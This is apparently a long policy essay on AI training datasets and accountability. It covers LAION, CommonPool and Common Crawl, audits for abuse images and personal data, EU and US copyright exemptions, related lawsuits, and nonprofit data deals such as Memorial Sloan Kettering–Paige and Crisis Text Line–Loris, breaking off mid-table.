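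Baio's older example was MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset that researchers at the University of Washington assembled from photographs shared on Flickr. It contained about 4.7 million faces belonging to some 672,000 people. The researchers asked users to agree to use it only for non-commercial research, but technology companies obtained it and used it to develop and test their systems. The university withdrew it in 2020. Many of the photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures under Creative Commons licences, but that was hardly consent to face recognition, and the people pictured had not consented even to reuse.

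The newer example was WebVid, a dataset of 10.7 million short clips, about 52,000 hours of video, that a group at Oxford University collected from the stock-footage agency Shutterstock. Meta used it to train Make-A-Video, a text-to-video system it announced the day before Baio's post. Meta could have paid Shutterstock for a licence but instead used a dataset that academics had gathered for research.

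These cases differ in how involved the company was in collecting the data. Nobody has shown that Meta commissioned WebVid, or that any company asked for MegaFace. Both look more like innocent reuse than regulatory arbitrage. Baio's argument fits Stability AI better because the company sponsored LAION, paid for the training and sold the product. But LAION had started work on an earlier dataset before Stability AI became involved, and many of its volunteers simply wanted an open alternative to what OpenAI and Google had built in private.

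The word "laundering" is also slightly inaccurate, because money launderers hide where the money came from, while LAION published its sources, code and filtering thresholds. Responsibility is what gets lost, and that can happen without anyone intending it. The phrase is still used, however. The News Media Alliance, a trade body for American newspapers and magazines, used it in an April 2026 letter to Common Crawl, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes*.

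### The dispute over Common Crawl

That letter followed Alex Reisner's investigation of Common Crawl, which The Atlantic published in November 2025. According to a summary by PPC Land, a marketing trade site, Reisner found that the archive contained millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that normally charge readers, including The New York Times, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal. Many news sites send the full text of an article to the reader's browser and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it saves the whole article.

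Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), writing that the crawler does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. Reisner's and Skrenta's descriptions of how the crawler works can both be accurate, because the crawler requests a page as any browser would and the publisher's server sends the article. A publisher could prevent this by checking for a subscription before sending the text. But Skrenta also wrote that "we do not scrape paywalled material", which is hard to reconcile with Reisner's findings unless an article stops counting as paywalled once the server has sent its full text.

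The more damaging part of the investigation concerns the removal of articles from Common Crawl's archive. In July 2023 The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and that November a spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. In 2024 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, secured a promise that the crawler would stop copying its members' sites (Rights Alliance, *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content*, 2024). The alliance had also asked Common Crawl to remove the old copies, and in December 2024 Common Crawl's attorney told it that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers heard figures of 70 and 80 percent. Reisner searched the archive and still found large quantities of articles from the Times and the Danish publishers. He found no sign that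 anyone had modified a content file since 2016.

The search tool on Common Crawl's website is the only way for a non-technical person to look inside the archive. Reisner found that for more than 1,000 domains, the tool wrongly returned "no captures" for some crawls. Many of those domains belonged to publishers that had sent legal requests. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

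Skrenta replied that the archive's files are "immutable" and that editing them after publication would break their integrity. Common Crawl therefore responds to a removal request by filtering the site out of later crawls and hiding it from the public search tools. Skrenta called this standard practice in web archiving and said that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works, not an attempt to deceive. He added that no one at Common Crawl had ever claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete.

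The technical point has some merit. Each file contains pages from many websites, and an index records where each page begins, so removing one page means rewriting both the file and the index. That makes deletion laborious but far from impossible. The News Media Alliance pointed out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time. Skrenta's reply also doesn't explain the attorney's figure of 50 percent. If Common Crawl only hides pages from its index, it is unclear what half of the content had been removed from.

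The publishers may have a legal claim over those statements even if the archive does not infringe copyright. Tobitt reports that lawyers for Digital Content Next, the trade body behind the June 2026 demand, are looking at whether Common Crawl fraudulently or negligently misled publishers. Skrenta declined to comment on that letter. Common Crawl is still crawling and released another 2.16 billion pages in October 2026.

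The two sides also disagree about Common Crawl's funding. The founder's family foundation, the Elbaz Family Foundation Trust, supported Common Crawl almost alone for 15 years. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each. Citing tax filings, the News Media Alliance says that at least 8 of the 13 donors in 2024 were directly or closely affiliated with leading AI companies or data brokers, and that these donors gave more than 60 percent of that year's donations. Skrenta says that donations from outside the family trust are a small fraction of what Common Crawl needs to operate and that no donor controls what it collects or removes.

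The two figures measure different things. The alliance counted gifts from data brokers and a Schmidt foundation along with those from AI companies, and compared them with other donations. Skrenta compared gifts with running costs, which he has put in the millions of dollars. Neither figure includes the value of the free storage that Amazon, which also develops AI models, has provided since 2012. Some of the companies that benefit most from the archive therefore help keep it going, and publishers have no comparable leverage over it, though none of this proves that donors influenced a decision.

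### What audits of the image datasets found

Several research teams have examined the image datasets, mostly for sexual content, toxicity and bias. The audit with the largest consequences came from David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who looked for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B in 2023. Possessing such images is a crime in the US, so Thiel could not download the pictures to inspect them. He used the scores that LAION had attached to each link to pick out the links most likely to lead to sexual images, and sent these to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. PhotoDNA finds only images that investigators have already catalogued, so Thiel also searched for entries that CLIP considered similar to the matches, and ran a classifier built to detect new material. The Canadian Centre for Child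 Protection, which can lawfully examine such images, checked the results.

Thiel reported 3,226 suspected entries in December 2023, of which outside checks had confirmed 1,008. That is a tiny share of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, but the method could miss many because it gave no result for dead links or for images that LAION's scores had wrongly marked as safe.

LAION took the dataset down that month. In August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion's public release, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION worked with the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which hold lists of known abuse images, and reported removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had confirmed.

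Hong and colleagues looked for personal information in CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that academic researchers released in April 2023. Its curators used Common Crawl's snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022 to download 16.8 billion images with their captions. They filtered out sexual and toxic material and duplicates, published a table of 12.8 billion links, and warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. Hong and colleagues examined a sample of roughly 0.1 percent and found credit card and passport numbers. Scaling up from the sample, they estimated that at least 136,000 images in the full dataset showed résumés.

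The curators had tried to protect people by detecting faces and blurring them during download. Hong and colleagues estimated that the detector had missed at least 100 million images of real faces. In the curators' tests it found about 90.5 percent of faces, compared with 93.75 percent for a commercial system from Amazon, which would still have missed a very large number at this scale. Users can also switch the blurring off. The table gives the position of every detected face so that the download tool can blur it, and anyone who wants to collect faces can use the same coordinates.

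Both sets of curators offered people a way to remove themselves. For CommonPool, Hugging Face lets people search for their data and opt out through Spawning AI. LAION's search tool has since gone offline. Hong and colleagues argue that these are not meaningful forms of consent, because people first have to suspect that they are in a dataset they have probably never heard of.

Privacy law does not reliably make anyone accountable for personal data in a released dataset. California's statute covers for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it might not apply to the academics who compiled CommonPool, though it would probably apply to a large company that downloaded it. The statute also excludes much of the information people have made public themselves. Oregon's law covers many nonprofits but has a similar exclusion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects personal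 data even when it is public and applies to organizations of any size, although it makes some allowances for research. A European whose passport is in CommonPool can therefore complain to a regulator, while a Californian may have to find out which companies used the dataset, and companies often do not disclose that.

### A licence that permits what its authors do not condone

CommonPool's curators say they intend it for academic research and do not condone its use to train deployed models. Yet they released the table of links under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use the material for any purpose, including commercial use, as long as they give credit. A company can therefore train a product on CommonPool against the curators' wishes without breaking their licence.

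A request in an accompanying document does not restrict what a licence permits unless the licence makes the request a condition. LAION-5B had the same problem. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using it only for academic research and advised against deploying models trained on it without carefully studying their behaviour. But LAION released its list under the same licence, and the companies behind Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have all disclosed training on LAION's data.

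The curators could have chosen a non-commercial licence, though it might not have achieved much. The licence covers only the table, since the curators do not own the pictures. In the US, copyright protects little in a list of web addresses and other people's captions, so a company might argue that it never needed permission to use the table. A university would also have to find out that a company had used the data and be willing to sue. However, a non-commercial licence would have settled whether the company knew it was violating the terms, and lawyers at a large company tend to ask about that before a product ships.

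Common Crawl's terms require users to indemnify it, meaning that they promise to cover its losses if their use of the data leads to a claim. The terms specifically mention training AI, which the News Media Alliance reads as an invitation to AI companies. The indemnity is also a rare case in this chain of someone writing down who should pay, in this case the user. It protects only Common Crawl, so publishers gain nothing from it directly.

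### Why openness may still be better

The people who built these datasets have a strong argument that the problems are known only because the data were open. Schuhmann and colleagues said that releasing LAION-5B would give the community its first opportunity to audit a dataset of this size, and people did audit it. Google had by then trained its ALIGN and BASIC models on private collections of 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion image-text pairs. Those collections also came from the web and may well have contained the same kinds of images, but nobody outside Google could run Thiel's test on them. If critics punish only the groups that publish their data, the sensible response is to stop publishing, which would leave less to audit.

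LAION's work also let researchers outside the big companies check published results. They trained their own version of CLIP on 400 million of LAION's image-text pairs and came close to OpenAI's performance on a range of tests. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that this research had become concentrated in a few industrial labs because there was no public data. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) make a related point about web users in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*. Publishers are responding to AI companies with lawsuits and blocking, while technology firms lock up data through exclusive deals. As a result, less information is openly available, and the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear from public view.

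This seems right, and it's a good reason not to treat LAION as worse than a company that keeps its data secret. But an audit is only part of accountability in Bovens's sense. The auditor can ask questions and pass judgement, but the consequences must come from elsewhere. LAION withdrew its dataset because its reputation and legal position were at risk. Thiel's audit put much less pressure on the companies that had already trained on the dataset.

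Timing also weakens the reply. LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months when Thiel reported, and Hong and colleagues' audit of CommonPool came two years after that dataset's release. Both audits could have happened before release, since a curator can give a few qualified outsiders early access. LAION could also have matched its links against lists of known abuse images at the start, with the same obvious partners it later worked with to do so. Openness made the audits possible, but it did not require giving the public the data before the auditors.

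### What anyone can do once copies have spread

A dataset recall works only if the people who hold copies cooperate. When LAION released its cleaned list, it encouraged anyone with the old version to switch, and it designed the new list so that they could compare it with the old one and clean up their own copies. A university would probably do so, if only because keeping the old images might be a crime. LAION could not force anyone to comply, and it could not check who had.

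By the time of the audit, Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its smaller subsets, including half a million in October 2024. One user can account for many downloads, so the number of separate copies is probably much lower. Other groups have filtered Common Crawl's text into more than 50 further datasets, which people have downloaded tens of millions of times. Deleting an article from Common Crawl's own files would not change any of those datasets.

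Gated access is meant to deal with this in advance. Users give their names and accept terms before they can download anything, so the curator knows whom to contact and has a contract to enforce. The approval process mostly burdens students and small groups, who may wait weeks. But MegaFace users also had to accept research-only terms, and companies still obtained the dataset. Gating does little if the university running it approves nearly everyone and never follows up. It would help more with a small, sensitive dataset than with a list of web links, which is easy to pass on.

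A less demanding option is to require attribution. Stefan Baack, who wrote Mozilla's study, suggested that Common Crawl make users say when they have used its data, which would help publishers find out which models contain their work. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the suggestion and did not plan to adopt it. "We can't police that whole thing," he said, comparing Common Crawl to "a bunch of dusty bookshelves". He is right that 18 staff cannot police the AI industry, but if most companies followed an attribution rule, it would help publishers even if Common Crawl never sued anybody. At present, publishers often need a lawsuit to find out how their data was used.

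Opting out before collection is more effective than any of these, and apparently does developers little harm. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper which found that language models trained only on sites that permit crawling acquired almost as much general knowledge as models trained on everything. Common Crawl has always honoured robots.txt, the file in which websites state such preferences, but most publishers did not think to use it against AI until 2023, and the snapshots CommonPool draws on end in 2022. CommonPool's download tool respects a tag on an individual image but not a site's current robots.txt, so a site owner who has since decided to opt out would have to tag each image separately.

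Trained models are the hardest thing to recall, because they contain no separate file for each photograph. A developer can block certain outputs or train a new version without the image, but people who downloaded the old weights can keep using them. If a company has kept its model private, regulators have one strong remedy, which is to make the company delete it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. But Everalbum had collected the pictures itself, and the commission generally has no authority over charities. To use the same remedy on a model trained from a nonprofit's dataset, the commission would have to show that the company itself did something unfair or deceptive, and the company would first argue that it had downloaded the data from a public website.

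## Can companies use research exemptions to avoid rules that would bind them?

Under EU copyright law, a university can copy web pages for automated analysis even if the publisher has forbidden it, while a company has to respect the refusal. The EU's AI Act also regulates research more lightly than products. A company could gain by leaving the copying to a nonprofit, or by describing its own work as research. How much it gains depends on the limits of each exemption.

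### Reliance, arbitrage and evasion

Suppose thousands of news sites have told AI developers not to copy their articles. A university that copies them anyway, to study how political language is changing, uses its research exemption as lawmakers intended. A company that copies them for a chatbot and tells a court that its product team is a research institute is committing evasion, because it breaks the law and hides it. Regulatory arbitrage falls between these. If the company instead pays an independent lab to collect the articles and publish a model that the company can build on, everyone may have followed the rules, yet a commercial product is built on articles that publishers told AI developers not to copy.

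Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this kind of conduct "avoision", an existing legal term for behaviour between avoidance and evasion. They apply the term only to conduct that follows the letter of the law, goes against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. In their discussion of the AI Act, they cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A firm facing both figures has reason to look for a cheaper route that is still technically legal.

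The conduct they describe is mostly hypothetical. The Act is new, and they found "little documentation" of firms behaving this way in response to it, so they argue from older cases. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption from international whaling rules. In the US, several companies accused of infringing patents have claimed that their commercial work was experimental use, and the courts rejected the defence. The patent cases are probably the better guide to AI and copyright, because in both areas a private party can sue and a judge decides what counts as research.

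The test of intent is the hardest to apply. EU lawmakers wanted to protect authors, but they also wanted universities to work with companies, and the preamble to the copyright directive expressly lets research bodies rely on private partners for their data mining. So when a company benefits from a university's copying, people can reasonably disagree about whether the company has defeated or served the law's purpose.

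### The two mining exceptions

Text and data mining means using software to find information in digital material, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Analysing a work doesn't infringe copyright, but the software usually has to copy the work first, and copying requires permission or an exception. The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market created two exceptions, and national laws put them into effect.

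Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out of it, and a website's terms of use cannot override it. Article 4 covers everyone else, for any purpose, but owners can opt out by reserving the right to mine their works. For online works, they should do this in a machine-readable form, such as a robots.txt file. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, and neither entitles the owner to payment.

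If an owner has not opted out, a company can therefore copy nearly as freely as a university can. The research exemption helps a company only where owners have validly opted out. Few had done so in 2021, when LAION was downloading images. Many publishers now use robots.txt against AI crawlers, so the exemption covers much more material that companies cannot otherwise mine, and they are more tempted to use an exemption meant for research organizations.

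Under Article 2(1) of the directive, the research exemption covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. The body must operate not for profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it can get preferential access to its results.

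That last condition covers both a company's control over a lab and its preferential access to the results, and either can exist without the other. A lab is clearly outside the exemption if its majority member is a company that sees its models six months before anyone else. A university that sells a company an early look at its results, but takes no instructions from it, still qualifies. A lab that a company controls but that publishes everything to everyone on the same day is harder to classify. It seems to qualify under the article's wording, because nobody gets preferential access. But the directive's preamble refers to control that *could* lead to such access, so a court might ask what the company could have demanded.

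### Kneschke v. LAION

Robert Kneschke, the Berlin photographer who sued LAION, had offered a picture through a stock photo agency, which displayed a watermarked preview on its website. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded the preview to check it against its caption, and LAION added the preview's link to its dataset. Since at least January 2021, the agency's terms had prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Kneschke asked the Hamburg Regional Court to order LAION not to copy his picture again.

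The court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exemption. It accepted that LAION had copied the picture without consent, but held that compiling a dataset counts as scientific research if the aim is to gain knowledge from it later. The court found LAION's purpose non-commercial because it gave the dataset away, even though companies might use the data too. The judges ruled only on the creation of the dataset, which they treated as separate from training a model and from using that model to make pictures.

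They were much less sure that LAION could have relied on the general exception, because they leaned towards treating the agency's plain English ban as machine-readable. Otherwise, AI developers could use the exception to build ever better text-reading models without having to use those models to read opt-outs.

The appeal court disagreed about the ban and upheld the dismissal under both exceptions in December 2025, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The court found that Kneschke could rely on his agency's opt-out, but had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret it. LAION's program could compare captions with images, but the judges said this did not mean it could evaluate long terms of use, heise online's *AI Training* reports. The court also found that Kneschke was not entitled to payment, because the legislature had chosen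 not to require any.

This reasoning limits how long the ruling will be useful to developers. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains that whether an opt-out is machine-readable depends on the technology available at the time of the download. The same sentence on the website might therefore bind a company that downloads the picture today, when an ordinary chatbot can read terms of use.

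Kneschke also argued that LAION was too close to the AI industry to count as a research organisation. He pointed out that one of its co-founders worked at Stability AI and that the company had allegedly helped finance the dataset. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the first court did not accept the co-founder's job as evidence of decisive influence, and it placed the burden of proof on Kneschke. Bird & Bird report that the appeal court also did not regard gifts of computing power or a $5,000 payment for access to data as control over the research agenda. Some LAION members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, but that mattered only if they used their position in LAION to represent their employers.

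This is a fair reading of the directive, which covers control but not sympathy or dependence. But it makes the exclusion hard for an outsider to use. A photographer cannot see who proposed a research project or what a sponsor said in private, and German courts do not order document disclosure as broad as US courts do. The test also does not cover the kind of influence involved in mission drift. A lab that needs one company's computers may choose projects the company will like without being told to.

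Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Bird & Bird say the court extended the mining exception to the training of generative AI. Technology's Legal Edge says the court expressly limited itself to the comparison of picture and caption. Germany's Federal Court of Justice summarised the ruling more narrowly, too, when it announced the hearing of Kneschke's further appeal. In its summary, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC translated in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the comparison was already mining, so it was irrelevant whether later training would qualify.

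The Federal Court heard the appeal on 3 September 2026. According to an agency report in UNTERNEHMEN-HEUTE's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining involves large quantities of data, whereas LAION had looked at one picture and one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of mining. The German statute supports LAION on this point because it defines mining as the analysis of one or more works.

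Koch also said that the court would have to consult the EU's Court of Justice if the directive left questions open. A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the German judges were poised to do so. They are due to announce their decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer the case, Kneschke will probably wait more than another year, but the EU court could then settle what counts as a research organisation in every member state.

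### When the defendant is a company

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. When its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, the chatbot reproduced much of the lyrics with web search switched off. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

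The court distinguished between assembling training text and training a model on it. The general mining exception can cover copies made while assembling the text, because they exist only to make analysis possible. During training, however, a model may go beyond extracting information and memorise a whole text in its parameters. The court held that the memorised text is itself a copy, and that the exception doesn't cover it because it serves no further analysis. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not permit training on protected works at all.

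OpenAI tried to rely on the research exemption and failed. A company can in theory qualify by reinvesting all its profits in research or by carrying out a public mission that the state recognises, but OpenAI had not claimed to do either. It appealed to the higher court in Munich.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in a similar dispute at the High Court in London. Britain's mining exception is narrower than the EU's. It covers only non-commercial research, and a researcher who passes a copy to somebody else without the owner's permission infringes copyright. Stability AI would have struggled to fit its product within that exception, but it never had to try, because Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any had taken place in Britain.

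Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making Stable Diffusion available there. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty did win a narrow trademark claim over early versions that had generated its watermark. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point.

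The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the cases differed. GEMA had chat logs containing the lyrics nearly intact. Getty argued that the model infringed because of how Stability AI made it, even if the finished weights contained no pictures. A developer whose model has memorised little is in a much better position under either ruling.

In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considered a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's Gemini had used its articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he thought the general exception usually permits a company to train on protected works if it has lawful access and respects opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt as a valid opt-out and thought a reservation in terms of use could suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand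 it. These views help both companies and photographers in Kneschke's position. However, the judges do not have to follow them, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on training were provisional. He considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles.

### One photograph, copy by copy

Kneschke's picture illustrates how little of this protection extends to those who use the data later. The table traces the picture from the agency's website to a commercial image generator. The steps after LAION's dataset are hypothetical, because the courts did not examine whether anyone had trained a model on the picture.

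| Copy | Who makes it | What may permit it | Does the permission pass to the next user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview on the website | The agency | Kneschke's licence | Only on the agency's terms |
| Download to check the caption | LAION | Both mining exceptions, according to the appeal court | No |
| Entry in LAION-5B | Nobody; the entry is a link and a caption | Nothing needed for the picture | There is no copy to pass on |
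| Download for training, and working copies | The developer | Article 3 for a research body; Article 4 for a company; fair use in the US | No |
| Memorised copy in the model, if there is one | The developer, then anyone who copies the weights | Neither mining exception, on the Munich court's reasoning | No |
| Close imitation shown to a customer | The company running the service | Neither mining exception | No |

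A company that uses LAION's list has to download the picture again from the agency's website. Because the company is making its own copy, at a later date, it needs its own exception. If the agency has added a machine-readable opt-out since 2021, a company in the EU has to obey it, even though LAION did not have to. The company would not learn of the change from LAION's list.

The research exemption permits copying for analysis, but it would not have given LAION a general right to publish the pictures themselves. German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a defined group working on the same research, and with individuals checking its quality, but the sharing must stop when that work is finished. LAION avoided this problem by publishing links, which also made every later user responsible for their own download.

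### Fair use in the United States

US courts decide case by case whether a use of copyrighted work is fair, and the law has no list of exempt research bodies. They weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. The first factor includes whether the use is commercial or serves nonprofit education. This gives a nonprofit an initial advantage, but doesn't guarantee that it will win or that a company will lose.

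The litigation over Google's book scanning shows that nonprofit status can offer only a modest advantage. Google scanned millions of library books and gave the libraries digital copies. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that a nonprofit group of libraries had made fair use of the scans by building a search tool and giving readers with disabilities access to the text. The following year, the same court held that Google's own search service was also fair use, despite its profit motive, because it served a different purpose from the books and did not substitute for them.

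A company's use does not count as non-commercial just because its customer's use does. In 1996 another appeals court ruled against a Michigan copy shop that sold packs of readings to university students without the publishers' permission. The shop argued that the students used the readings for education, but the judges looked at the shop's own use, which was to sell copies for profit.

More recent AI cases have also judged each use separately. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic had made fair use of books by training its models on them, because training transformed them into something very different. But he held that fair use did not cover the permanent library the company had built from pirated copies. That library included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that an independent developer had put online for AI researchers and that EleutherAI had included in one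 of its datasets. The collection's research origins did not protect Anthropic, which later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

An academic intermediary may have a stronger defence, as Baio argued. But the argument that training is transformative has been more useful to the company, and the company can make that argument about data it collected itself.

### The AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI, whereas the mining exceptions concern copying. The Act doesn't apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts most research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This second exemption covers companies as well as universities, so a company doesn't need a nonprofit partner to experiment in private.

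The EU AI Act's research exemption ends when somebody supplies the model for another purpose. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that offers the public a free "research preview" has therefore probably placed the model on the market. A university that posts a model with no business connected to it has a better argument that it has not.

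Releasing a model as open source brings a separate, partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, normally have to write technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. They can skip both if they release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still have to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It is also not meant for developers who charge for the model.

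Complete AI systems have their own open-source exemption, separate from the one for the models inside them. It does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited uses or systems with special transparency duties, such as chatbots. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants with a university's open model, the company must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, regardless of any exemptions the university had.

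The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, in a package known as the digital omnibus. The amendments would mainly postpone the high-risk requirements and simplify duties for smaller companies. The Commission did not propose changing the research and open-source exemptions described here.

Yew and colleagues suggest that firms might use these exemptions while keeping important details to themselves. The open-source exemption seems better suited to this, because a company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about its data beyond the required summary. Calling a product "research" is riskier, because the company has to either keep it from customers or persuade a regulator that all of those customers were study participants.

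### How much risk a company can shift

A company cannot shift the risk of its own actions. If it downloads a picture, stores a pirated book, or sells a chatbot that recites song lyrics, it needs its own legal justification, even if a nonprofit is at the start of the chain. Common Crawl's indemnity clause even shifts risk towards the company.

However, a company that makes no copies itself can benefit from a university's exemption without being covered by it. Suppose a university in Germany mines a million photographs whose owners have opted out, as Article 3 allows, and trains an image generator on them for a research project. The university publishes the weights, and a company sells a service based on them. The company never downloads a photograph, so if the weights contain no memorised pictures, it has probably copied nothing that belongs to the photographers and needs no exception.

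This is the strongest form of arbitrage that the copyright rules appear to leave open, and the decisive-influence test prevents only part of it. The test would deny the exemption to a university lab that the company controlled and that gave it the model first, but not to an independent lab that published the model for everyone, even if the company had paid for the computing. A photographer could still argue that the lab made the copies to supply a product and not for scientific research. That argument would be strong if the company had commissioned the model but weak if it had merely found the weights online.

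Stable Diffusion's path from the Munich group to Stability AI resembles this arrangement, but nobody has shown that the company chose it to get around opt-outs, which were still rare. The arrangement also has drawbacks for a company, which depends on a model that its competitors can use too and inherits whatever the model has memorised.

Companies have simpler ways to reduce their legal risk than research exemptions. They can train in a country with more favourable law, which was enough to remove the main copyright claim from Getty's case. They can also disclose little about their training data. Getty could not prove where the training took place, and the Hungarian publisher could not show that Google had trained on its articles. Neither approach requires a research partner, so research exemptions probably account for a small share of the risk that companies avoid.

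The AI Act's summaries of training content should make concealment somewhat harder. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to them as a way for owners to check whether developers respect opt-outs. But according to the Act's preamble, a company that fine-tunes a model already on the market has to account only for its own changes. The original developer has to describe the rest of the training data, and that developer may be a university lab whose project ended years ago.

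## What happens when a nonprofit licenses its data to a company its insiders part-own?

An exclusive licence, unlike open release, gives one company data that its competitors cannot get. The nonprofit can charge for that advantage, often by taking shares, and it knows who holds a copy, whereas LAION did not know who held copies of its data. But a nonprofit with shares also gains when the company uses the data more fully, so it has less reason to insist on strict conditions. If its directors or executives own shares too, some of the people responsible for getting the nonprofit a good price would profit if the company paid less. The patients or users described in the data usually have no part in the deal.

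### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

Pathologists examine tissue slides to diagnose cancer, and software can learn to do this from enough labelled examples. Memorial Sloan Kettering had 25 million slides, with diagnoses its pathologists had made over some 60 years. Three insiders founded Paige.AI to use them: Norman Selby, a member of the hospital board's executive committee; David Klimstra, chair of the pathology department; and Thomas Fuchs, head of a research lab there. All three held shares, and three more board members invested. The company's exclusive licence ran for eight years, according to NYS Science and Technology Law Center's *Should Board Members be Prohibited from Investing in or Holding Board Positions*.

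Hospital officials told ProPublica that they had not commissioned an independent valuation or invited competing bids. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said the hospital had relied on some investors to value the licence, with guidance from hedge fund leaders on its board. He also said board members had invested because outside investors would not. "We were desperate," he said. But Klimstra told colleagues that Google had twice asked for access to the slides and that the hospital had refused. Beattie denied that serious talks ever took place. Even if Beattie was right, a shortage of investors for a risky start-up doesn't mean that nobody else would have paid to use the archive, and the hospital could easily have found out by inviting bids.

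Klimstra told staff that an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people, had approved the project. Gregory Raskin, a hospital vice president, said 30 to 40 percent of patients typically do not consent to sharing. The hospital removed identifying details from those patients' images and notes, so their slides could still be included in the archive.

Paige launched in February 2018. Klimstra did not write to the pathology staff about his role until August, and some pathologists said they had learned of the deal online. They confronted the hospital's leaders at a meeting on 12 September, angry that the founders had received shares in a company built on everyone's work. Klimstra promised to give up his shares after reporters from ProPublica and The New York Times started asking questions, but before they published their investigation on 20 September. Nonprofit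 Quarterly (2018) reported that the hospital dropped "Harnessing Big Data" as the theme of its next fundraising drive.

About a week after the story, the hospital announced a moratorium on board members investing in its start-ups or joining their boards. ProPublica reported in *Facing Crisis, Sloan Kettering Tells Exec to Hand Over Profits From Biotech* that the moratorium applied only to new deals. So Paige kept its licence, and the board members could keep their shares.

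### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is a New York charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis, some of them suicidal. From February 2016, its website promised that it would "never ever ever" allow commercial use of these conversations. According to *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (Reierson, 2024), the promise had disappeared by 29 July 2017. Less than four months later, Loris.ai was formed as a for-profit company to make software that helps customer service agents handle difficult conversations. In January 2018, the charity licensed transcripts to Loris with identifying details removed. Nancy Lublin, who had co-founded the charity, was chief executive of both.

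The ownership figures below come from Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2020). The last column values each share at 80 cents, the price outside investors paid ($2 million ÷ 2.5 million shares).

| Holder, end of 2018 | Shares | Stake | Price of the shares | Value at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | 5,300,000 | 62% | $53 | $4.24 million |
| Lublin | 700,000 | 8% | $7 | $560,000 |
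| Outside investors | 2,500,000 | 29% | $2 million | $2 million |

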